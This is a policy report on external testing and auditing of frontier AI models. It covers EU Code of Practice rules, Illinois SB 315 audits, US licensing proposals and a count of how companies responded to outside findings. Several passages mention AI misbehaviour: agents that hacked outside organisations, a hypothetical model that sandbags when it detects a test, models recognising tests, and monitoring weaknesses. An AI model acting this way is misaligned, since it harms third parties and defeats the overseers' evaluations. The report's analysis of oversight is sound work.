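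## The European Union's requirement for external evaluators

The European Union expects developers of the most advanced models to have independent evaluators test them before release. The European Commission, which enforces the rules, can also test a model itself and, in extreme cases, take it off the market. But the rules leave many decisions to developers, and the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months.

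### From the AI Act to Appendix 3.5

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These are models at or near the frontier that could do serious harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires these developers to assess and reduce the risks.

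The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns this general duty into detailed steps. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may comply with the Act by other appropriate methods. A developer that ignores the Code hasn't automatically broken the law, but it must persuade the Commission that its own methods were equally good.

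By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer had signed.

Appendix 3.5 of that chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, in addition to their own testing. The commitment applies separately to each systemic risk, and every signatory must consider at least four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The published outside tests of GPT-5.6 covered parts of the first three. None was mainly about manipulation, and it is unclear whether OpenAI relied on an exemption, arranged tests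 it did not publish, or failed to meet the commitment.

A qualified evaluator needs expertise in the risk, experience testing models and good information security, and must agree to protect any trade secrets it sees. The glossary in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines an independent evaluator as having "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. This doesn't expressly rule out payment, so someone has to decide how much paid work amounts to dependence. "Operational" is just as hard to interpret, because a very strict reading would exclude anyone who needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

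The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, wants to score evaluators on how qualified and independent they are. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, reports that experts from 19 organisations discussed a proposal in July. Some of their suggestions were about how to score financial and management independence. The AI Office says its views may still change.

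### When a developer may do without

The main exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. For each risk, a developer would work through four steps:

1. Choose a reference model. It must either have been on the market before the Code came out or have passed a full risk assessment that the developer reported to the AI Office. The developer must know the model well, which the Code assumes if it built the model, and have no other reason to think the risk unacceptable.
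2. Check that the new model does not create a materially different way for the harm to happen.
3. Run quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The new model must not score higher than the reference on any of them, apart from negligible error and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
4. Look for any other known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and leave a safety margin for what the developer doesn't know.

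If the new model fails any step, the developer needs external evaluators for that risk. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol probably could not have used GPT-5.5 as its reference for biological weapons, because Sol did clearly better on specialist biological knowledge. The two smaller models in the GPT-5.6 family might have been able to use Sol. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a similar approach for Anthropic's models. If Anthropic had shown that its largest model, Opus, was safe, it could apply similar safeguards to the smaller Sonnet and Haiku and do less work on them. This approach is sensible because evaluators are scarce.

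The third step is easy to get wrong with small benchmarks, where finding no significant difference doesn't rule out a large gain. Since the Code requires a safety margin, the developer should have to show that a material gain is unlikely. Even if both models scored exactly 70%, each would have to answer about 1,800 questions for the 95% confidence interval for the difference to exclude a real gain of more than 3 percentage points.

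A weakness of the exemption is that a model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if no external evaluator ever tested it. This matters less as new models overtake the old ones.

The other exemption is for developers who can't find a qualified evaluator. They must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. Appendix 3.5 does not require them to get the AI Office's approval before using the exemption. A large developer would struggle to claim that nobody could test its model for hacking or deception, since Irregular and Apollo Research already run such tests, but the claim would be more believable for manipulation.

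Stricter standards for evaluators could make this exemption easier to use. If the AI Office's scoring system disqualifies half of the evaluators, more developers can truthfully say that they found no qualified one. It seems that a model that went through its full risk assessment without an external evaluator could also become the reference for later models, so one failed search might exempt several releases from external evaluation.

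### The Commission's own tests

The first draft of the Code listed the AI Office among the outsiders who would test the riskiest models before release, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. In the final Code, Appendix 3.5 leaves this testing to evaluators the developer appoints. Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself to check compliance when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, independent experts who advise it.

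The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets out what the Commission can demand for such an evaluation, including the model's weights, the infrastructure that runs the model and every level of access that the developer's employees have. To keep the developer from learning the test questions, the Commission can also order it to switch off logging, whereas UK AISI can only request this.

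*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that a developer that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage. Before imposing a fine, it must give the developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. American developers have no comparable published procedure for the kind of intervention that removed Anthropic's models in June.

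By early December 2026 the Commission had made little use of these powers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, about three weeks after enforcement began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the requests covered issues such as security, external evaluation and monitoring.

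*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. The same report, cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), said that both companies had already voluntarily supplied documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient. In September, a Commission spokesman had warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). There is still no public sign that the Commission has evaluated a model under Article 92, appointed an expert to do so or ordered a developer to change anything.

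The investigation may also clarify which models the Act covers. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no power over the incidents. This argument is strongest for the research prototype that OpenAI blamed for most of the Hugging Face attack and never intended to release, and weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and was generally released during the incident. If the lawyers are right, the Commission will have little power over internal use, where some of the most worrying behaviour has occurred.

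### Who does which job

The table compares an evaluator whom a developer appoints with the Commission's own evaluation.

| | Developer's external evaluator | Commission or its appointed expert |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Appendix 3.5 of the Code | Article 92 of the AI Act |
| Timing | During the full risk assessment, normally before release | When the Commission decides to evaluate |
| Access | "Adequate", agreed with the developer | Set by the Commission, up to weights and employee-level access |
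| Independence | No dependence on the developer being assessed | Commission considers ties to any AI developer |
| Recipient of results | Developer, which reports to the AI Office | Commission |
| Possible consequence | Developer adds safeguards or delays release | Required changes, restriction or recall |

Private evaluators do the routine testing, and the AI Office checks whether the developer chose suitable evaluators and took their findings into account. It would be worthwhile for the Commission to repeat a private test when a developer has claimed an exemption on weak evidence, or when the private evaluator lacked the access to reach a firm conclusion. The Commission has too few staff to repeat every test. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the responsible unit had 36 people. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter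 expected the chapter to cover 5 to 15 developers, which would leave between two and seven staff for each. They had called for an AI safety unit of 100 people.

The Commission could fill the gap by hiring private evaluators as its experts, but its independence rules may make this difficult. It must consider any contracts an expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo have tested models under agreements with several developers. That work gave them their experience and would count against them, though it would not automatically disqualify them.

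The two roles also have separate standards. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) excluded Commission-appointed experts from the scope of the July workshop's discussion, so an organisation could qualify for one role and not the other.

### How much access is "appropriate"

Appendix 3.4 requires developers to give evaluators "adequate access", including access to the model's internal workings "as appropriate". The glossary allows "appropriate" methods to follow best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. It defines best practice as the methods that developers of these models accept as best. If all these developers gave evaluators little access, they could call that best practice. Martino Lena (2026) argues more broadly in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office has to enforce definitions that still depend partly on the companies'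 own criteria.

To make the term more precise, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels and matches each to one of the standards in the glossary.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send prompts and read outputs, sometimes including written reasoning | Minimal | Best practice |
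| AL2 | Grey-box: see some internals, such as the probability of each possible next word | Substantial | State of the art |
| AL3 | White-box: see all internals and retrain the model | Comprehensive | More innovative |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates or low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3 for step changes or when a release depends on the result.

Some tests are possible with limited access but take less work with more. If a model gives a specific forbidden answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who samples it 1,000 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing that answer. With grey-box access, the evaluator can often calculate the answer's probability directly from the probabilities of its words.

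Other tests require changing the model itself, which is impossible without white-box access. Suppose a model can answer questions about dangerous laboratory work but deliberately answers badly when it detects signs of a test. An evaluator who can only send prompts sees a score of, say, 40% and can't tell whether the model could do better. An evaluator who can fine-tune the model, or train it further, can use the correct answers to 50 questions and then ask unrelated ones. If the score rises to 75%, the model could probably have answered many of those questions before the fine-tuning, because 50 answers could not have taught it so much.

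Access to a helpful-only model and its full written reasoning, which METR had for GPT-5.6, still counts as black-box access on this scale. Such access is valuable, but the evaluator still has to rely on what the model writes.

Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage the security risks of deeper access, for example by letting evaluators run white-box tests through a controlled interface without giving them the weights. The Commission can legally demand the deepest access, including the weights themselves, while private evaluators with more testing experience have to negotiate for access.

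### What signatories have published

The companies promise less in their own safety frameworks than the Code requires. Charnock and colleagues note in their paper on embedded assessments that Anthropic and Google DeepMind commit to external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible". These phrases allow more exceptions than Appendix 3.5 does, but they don't prove a breach, because a company can follow the Code without repeating its wording in a global framework.

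The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In 2025, before the Commission could enforce the rules, Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-5.6, the published accounts give the testing time only for the four red teams, so readers can't check whether OpenAI met the guideline for the other evaluators.

Before releasing a model, signatories send the AI Office a Model Report, which must state whether and how external evaluators influenced the decision to go ahead. The public gets at most a summary. Under the Code, signatories must also give a suitable number of evaluators free access to test a model after its release, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Appendix 3.5 contains no such limit for evaluators who test before release, so it may be compatible with OpenAI's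 contract clause requiring written approval before publication.

A developer could meet every formal condition and still learn nothing, for example by hiring a qualified evaluator who spends 20 days on tests the model easily recognises. The tests of GPT-5.6 did produce results, but little of the credit belongs to the Code, because OpenAI was inviting outside testers well before it existed.

Comparing signatories with other developers would be a better way to measure the Code's effect. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the practices of eight companies with Appendices 3.4 and 3.5. The companies include Anthropic and OpenAI, which signed the Code, and Meta and DeepSeek, which did not. The comparison dates from November 2025, nine months before enforcement began. If a repeat found that only the signatories had since given evaluators more time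 and deeper access, that would be some evidence that the rules were working. However, signatories may also be the companies that were already most willing to accept outside testing.

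## Illinois SB 315, the first law to require audits

Illinois is the first US state to make large AI developers hire outside auditors. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Unlike the EU's code of practice, SB 315 doesn't exempt developers that can't find a qualified reviewer. But it requires auditors to check a developer's compliance, not to test its models. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028, so no audits have taken place under this law yet.

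### Which developers and which dangers

SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. That threshold is ten times the EU's. A "large frontier developer" is one that has trained or begun training such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers need a safety framework and an audit.

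The computing threshold may leave out important models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. If Kaplan's figures count everything the statute counts, the framework and the audit would not have to cover those models. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if even one of its models exceeded the threshold, but the law would not apply to a company that kept all its models below it.

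The framework must address "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft "with no meaningful human oversight". An attack on a power grid in which a criminal closely directed the model therefore seems to fall outside the definition, although help for human hackers is one of the main risks the US government tests for. The definition also leaves out large-scale manipulation, which the EU code includes.

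From 2028, each large developer must write, publish and follow a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. These include its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and its response to incidents. The framework must also cover internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The federal executive order largely does not cover internal use.

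The law does not specify where a developer must set its thresholds or how safe its models must be. A developer has to describe its approach to outside assessment, but a policy of rarely using outside assessment might meet that requirement. The developer can also weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### What section 10(d) requires

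Section 10(d) requires an annual audit of the developer's compliance with section 10 of the Act. Section 10 covers the framework, the transparency report that a developer publishes with each new model, and the summaries of internal risk that it sends to the state's emergency management agency. It also requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so the auditor checks whether they do. The audit need not cover the duties to report serious incidents to the state and to protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections.

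Morrison Foerster describes these as safety audits of frontier models, which makes them sound broader than they are. A clause in Section 10 might still let a determined auditor go further. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and an auditor checking compliance might have to examine the test results behind a statement, or even rerun a test. The clause exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

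The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Auditors need no licence or state approval. They must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm that had worked with a few specialists might qualify. The fee can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether this rule would bar Accenture, for example, from auditing Anthropic, given the large investment the two companies are making in their partnership. The Act also doesn't require a cooling-off period or rotation of auditors, and it doesn't ban auditors from selling consulting services to the same client.

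Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but AI auditors largely do not. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) found little or no agreement on the practices and procedures for compliance audits of AI. *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (July 2025), an audit letter from the auditing firm BABL AI, also noted that there were no generally accepted standards.

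The auditor has a legal right to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. METR has had to negotiate for such access. The developer can require auditors to read documents on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking.

The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy, from which it may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security or public safety. The Act doesn't require auditors to say publicly whether redactions affected their conclusions, though METR does so for Anthropic's redactions.

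State officials also receive the redacted version. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports in officials' possession from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some. But the Act gives officials no clear right to demand an unredacted report.

A bad report has no automatic consequences. The developer doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations, and the Act gives the state no power to take a model off the market. The attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its own framework or for not having an audit. The maximum penalty is $1 million the first time and $3 million for each later violation. For a company that only just qualifies as large, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue, while the EU's fines can reach 3%. If a thorough audit cost a hypothetical $2 million, that would be twice the maximum penalty for a first skipped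 audit. Bad publicity would probably worry most developers more than the fine.

### An imagined audit

Suppose a developer called Northfield has $2 billion in revenue and one frontier model. In its framework, Northfield promises that staff will give the model 20 questions about biological weapons before each release. If the model answers 16 or more correctly, Northfield must add safeguards. It also promises to review the risks of a new model before staff use it extensively.

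In February 2028, Northfield asks three firms for proposals and picks an accounting firm that has two AI safety researchers on contract. The two companies agree on a fixed fee and confidentiality terms. The auditors turn section 10 and the framework into a list of statements they can check, such as "Northfield ran the biological test before release". *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* calls this approach a criterion audit and models it on financial auditing.

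In April the auditors read the unredacted documents at Northfield's offices, interview staff and inspect a sample of records. They confirm from the records that the model took the biological test before release and answered 14 questions correctly, and that a senior manager approved the release, so they mark this item as compliant. They also find that hundreds of engineers used the model for three weeks before the internal risk review, which is a material deviation from the framework.

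The auditors deliver their report in June. They find that Northfield substantially complied, describe the late review, and recommend that its systems block access to new models until a review is complete. Northfield publishes the report in July with some redactions. The attorney general could sue over the late review, or decide that a penalty of at most $1 million isn't worth a court case.

This audit would be useful because without it the public would probably not have heard about the late review. But a very weak biological test would also pass the audit. With 14 correct answers out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate runs from 48% to 85%, so the true rate could easily be above Northfield's 80% threshold. A model with a true rate of exactly 80% would score below the threshold 37% of the time. The staff might also have used a poor setup, or questions the model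 had seen in training. Northfield promised only to run the test and act on the score, so none of these weaknesses would be a deviation.

The auditors could object if Northfield had claimed that the test ruled out dangerous help with biological weapons, since that claim might be misleading. They would have much less to object to if Northfield had published only the score and the threshold. They could still choose to criticise the test, but the Act only requires them to make recommendations about compliance.

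The law may even reward companies for promising less. If Northfield had a 3% chance of breaking any given promise during a year, and the failures were independent, it would have a 26% chance of breaking at least one promise in a framework of 10 and an 84% chance in a framework of 60. A careful company with a demanding framework could therefore get a worse report than a careless company with a modest one, so readers would have to compare the frameworks as well as the audit results.

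### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has already tried compulsory audits of AI. Its Local Law 144, which passed in 2021 and took effect on 5 July 2023, requires employers to get an independent "bias audit" of certain software they use for hiring or promotion. According to SHRM's *AI Bias Audits Are Coming*, employers must repeat the audit each year and publish the findings, which are meant to show whether the software discriminates by race or gender.

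The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, studied the law through 15 interviews with 17 practitioners and experts. It could identify only about 20 employers in the city that had completed and published an audit, and it concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create a strong auditing system that made hiring fairer.

One reason may be the law's narrow definition of the software it covers. According to the National Law Review, an employer needs an audit if it relies solely on the software's score or ranking, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer that treats the score as one factor among several can conclude that it needs no audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) also cites the law's scope as a reason, and that scope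 seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

The figure of 20 can't be turned into a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many employers use software that the law covers. The researchers may also have missed some audits. New York City's *CEP5 Data Profile* (2025), which is about hiring by the city's own agencies, lists the lack of a central place to publish audit reports as a problem. This uncertainty is a weakness of the law, since outsiders can't tell an employer that needs no audit from one that is ignoring the rules.

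Illinois should find it much easier than New York did to notice a missing audit. Its law covers a handful of well-known companies, which must file disclosure statements from 2027, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. A company could still avoid the law by keeping its training below 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders would struggle to verify that it had. But New York's experience gives more reason to worry about the quality of audits than about their number, because both laws let a company hire its own auditor, in a field without settled standards, to answer a narrow question.

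### Other American designs

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use much the same definitions and structure as the Illinois law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), but neither requires an audit (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). John Bailey defends the lighter approach in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

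Several other proposals rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private reviewers that a public body has licensed or approved. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists most of them. The most ambitious are two bills by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that the stricter rules in the second bill, the FRONTIER Act, would apply to roughly five companies.

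The table compares these designs with the Illinois law. "Not stated" means that none of the sources named here gives the information.

| Design | Outside review required? | Who chooses and pays the reviewer | Government's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Yes, an annual compliance audit from 2028 | Developer | Penalties, but no power to block a model |
| California SB 53 (law) | No | Developer, if it uses one | Enforces disclosure and incident reporting |
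| New York RAISE Act (law) | No | Developer, if it uses one | Enforces disclosure and incident reporting |
| Great American AI Act (House draft, June 2026) | Yes, twice a year | Developer hires an IVO licensed by CAISI | Can revoke licences, seek injunctions and impose fines of up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill, July 2026) | Yes, an annual audit; the largest developers also need a licensed IVO | Developer hires the reviewer | Licenses IVOs; can suspend or restrict a model, even inside the company |
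| Anthropic's draft bill (October 2026) | Uses outside evaluators; whether always required not stated | No licence needed; payment not stated | Can block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk |
| California SB 813 (law) | No | Whoever wants a review; the company under review may pay | Approves IVOs and can withdraw approval |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (law) | No, a voluntary pilot | Company uses one of up to five approved IVOs; payment not stated | Sets the risk standards and selects the IVOs |
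| Ohio HB 628 (bill) | No | Not stated | Attorney general licenses IVOs and can revoke licences |

The Great American AI Act would close the gap in the Northfield example. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office, auditors would judge whether a framework achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", as well as whether the company follows it. An auditor could then fail Northfield for its weak biological test. This is much harder than checking records, because the auditor has to decide how much risk is acceptable and whether the available tests can measure it, and two competent auditors could easily disagree.

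For three years after enactment, the draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate AI development, which could remove the Illinois audit requirement. The FRONTIER Act would block only new state laws on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*. Illinois has partly prepared for a federal law by letting developers comply through federal rules that the state has designated as equivalent, but those rules must also require independent audits.

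Of the three federal proposals, Anthropic's draft would give the government the least power over a dangerous model. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that the bill would also override some state laws, and that Anthropic promised to rewrite that provision. Kalkar and colleagues describe the threshold for government action as an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an out-of-control model. A report like the one on Northfield could not meet that threshold, because a weak test provides no evidence of imminent danger.

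California's SB 813 provides for approved reviewers but does not require anyone to use them. According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. This gives companies some reason to pay for an audit, because a good result might help them in court. Illinois developers could also choose California's approved reviewers, but probably not for their first audits, because California has until 1 January 2028 to write its approval criteria and the Illinois duty to hire an auditor begins the same day.

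### Licensing, and who should pick the auditor

The main argument against the Illinois arrangement is that developers can shop for a lenient auditor. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and could go to another agency if the first didn't give them the top rating. Agencies gave top ratings to risky mortgage securities, and many investors relied on those ratings.

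Illinois requires a developer to publish any audit report within 30 days of receiving it, so a developer can't collect three reports and publish only the best. But it can still sound out several auditors before hiring one. If a quarter of auditors would overlook a particular fault, a randomly assigned auditor would have a 25% chance of overlooking it, while a developer that sounded out four would have a 68% chance of finding at least one who would. A developer could also dismiss a strict auditor before the report was finished and hire another, and the Act doesn't require it to tell anyone.

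A licence alone wouldn't solve this problem, since a developer could still look for the most lenient licensed auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) therefore proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. Industry fees would fund it, and participation would be voluntary. That would make the scheme easier to start, but companies with problems to hide would have less reason to join.

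Kalkar and colleagues want AI companies to pay compulsory fees, modeled on those that US public companies pay under federal law to fund the board overseeing their auditors. One body would decide which reviewers qualify, and a separately governed fund would choose and pay the reviewer for each job. The fund would keep a reserve for repeating disputed tests, and neither the AI companies nor the original reviewers could veto a repeat. Reviewers could not sell advice to the companies they assess. The Illinois Act lacks this last rule, which would be easy to add.

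The cost is harder to justify for a small industry. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposal to build a system of private assessors from scratch, arguing that with about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent. Reviewing five companies twice a year would mean ten reviews, which is little work to support an accreditor, a fund and several competing firms. Government assessment also has difficulties. CAISI has had trouble keeping a director, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies more open to political influence.

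Licensing could also make auditors scarcer, since strict rules on independence might disqualify many of the few people who can assess frontier models. Loose rules would let in firms with little expertise. Regulators also still lack an established qualification for AI auditors to test applicants against. Kalkar and colleagues suggest starting with what a regulator can check now, such as technical expertise and record-keeping, and tightening the rules as methods improve. They would also license reviewers for particular kinds of work, so approval to assess classroom software would not automatically cover hacking.

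The Center for Democracy and Technology sets out eight conditions for effective assessment and warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important ways AI causes harm, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its companion article, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), adds that it is still very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most.

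The Illinois law handles the second danger reasonably well, because a good audit gives a company no special protection from lawsuits. The Great American AI Act would protect the auditors. Kalkar and colleagues note that, under the act, people harmed by a model could sue the IVO that audited it only for wilful misconduct. This immunity might persuade more firms to become auditors, but it would also remove one of their main reasons to be careful.

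For the first danger, the Illinois law depends almost entirely on what developers put in their frameworks. The state's emergency management agency can recommend changes to the Act in its first annual report, due by 1 January 2029, but it will have seen at most one round of audits by then.

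## Whether companies act on outside findings: the Belfer Center count

Auditors under the Illinois law, like most other outside evaluators, can recommend changes but can't make a developer adopt them. The broadest evidence on what companies do with outside findings comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs that Stephen Casper and three colleagues published on 18 November 2026. For most of the serious problems outsiders had reported, the researchers found no public sign that the company had fixed them in response.

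### From 449 reports to 25 responses

The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed the findings in several steps.

| Step | Number | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 | – |
| Adverse findings that pointed to a credible hazard | 211 | 19% |
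| Findings that met the significant-risk criteria | 179 | 85% |
| Findings with a specific, proportionate and documented company response | 25 | 14% |

To be among the 211, a finding had to be empirical and concern a model or developer the researchers could identify. UK AISI's early scores for unnamed models would not qualify, because nobody could check what the company did next. The researchers used the developers' own published safety frameworks to judge whether a hazard was credible. This makes it harder for a company to dismiss a finding as irrelevant, though it may leave out dangers the frameworks don't cover. The researchers also set the criteria for significant risk in advance, so they could not adjust them after seeing which findings companies had ignored.

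To count, a response had to be a specific mitigation proportionate to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the outside finding. The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%.

The fixes that OpenAI and Anthropic made after government tests in 2025 would probably count as responses, because both companies described the work publicly. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused too few high-risk biology prompts, but OpenAI's system card omits this finding, so it would probably count as having no response. It would still count that way if OpenAI later tightened its filters without crediting SecureBio.

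The researchers also documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action, so companies were not required to act in the other 39.

### How many silent cases were quiet fixes

The 86% would equal the share of findings that companies ignored only if companies always publicised their fixes. Suppose they had fixed a fraction q of the 154 silent cases without saying so. The share of significant findings that they left alone would then be

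154(1 − q) / 179.

This share would be 65% if companies had quietly fixed a quarter of the silent cases, 43% if they had fixed half, and 22% if they had fixed three quarters. Companies would have acted on most of the significant findings only if they had quietly fixed at least 65 of the silent cases, or 42%.

Nobody outside the companies knows q. It is probably above zero, since companies have reasons to fix a flaw without announcing it. An announcement could lead attackers to related weaknesses or help someone who is suing the company. The company may also have found the flaw itself before the outsider reported it. David Rein found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, and Anthropic fixed one of them within 24 hours, but the detailed findings did not become public for about two months.

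There are also reasons to doubt that q is close to one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticises companies' safety frameworks as weakly enforced and notes that some companies have softened their pledges to pause. A company that keeps the right to change its rules can decide that a finding no longer requires action.

Companies therefore took no action on at most 86% of the significant findings, but the share still unresolved could be higher because a documented fix can fail. UK AISI, for example, expected to find more jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 like those OpenAI had already worked to fix. If five of the 25 documented responses had failed and companies had made no undocumented fixes, 89% of the significant findings would be unresolved.

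The figure needs much less adjustment as a measure of public accountability. A hospital that wants to use a model can't tell a flaw the developer fixed silently from one it ignored, and other developers whose models have the same flaw can't learn from a silent fix.

### Which findings reached the count

The headline figures combine findings from government institutes, academics and private evaluators, so they don't show whether companies take a government's findings more seriously. Separating the figures by type of evaluator could also mislead, because some problems are easier to fix than others. Companies can often patch a jailbreak in days, while a tendency to deceive may require retraining the model. If governments reported more jailbreaks and private evaluators reported more deception, companies would appear more responsive to governments even if they considered only how easy each problem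 was to fix.

Published reports also leave out some of the government's most important work. CAISI has published nothing about its tests of GPT-5.6, for example, so if a result led to a change, that change can't be matched to a public finding. Private evaluators' results can go unpublished too, because OpenAI's contracts require some testers to get its approval before publishing.

According to *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, 68% of the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards were internal, which leaves about 166 outside evaluations, or roughly two per card. Some outside results appear only in the developer's own documents, as Apollo Research's and UK AISI's did for GPT-5.6. The Belfer Center researchers collected reports that evaluators had published, so they may have missed some of these tests. A developer that describes an outsider's finding in its system card is likely to describe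 the fix as well, so leaving out these cases would make companies look less responsive than they are.

Other findings never reach a report. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk published by FAR.AI, says that people who find a flaw in an AI model usually keep quiet, email a single company or post it on social media. Ordinary software has better arrangements for reporting flaws, including rewards. Google alone paid researchers $12 million in one year for finding problems in its software.

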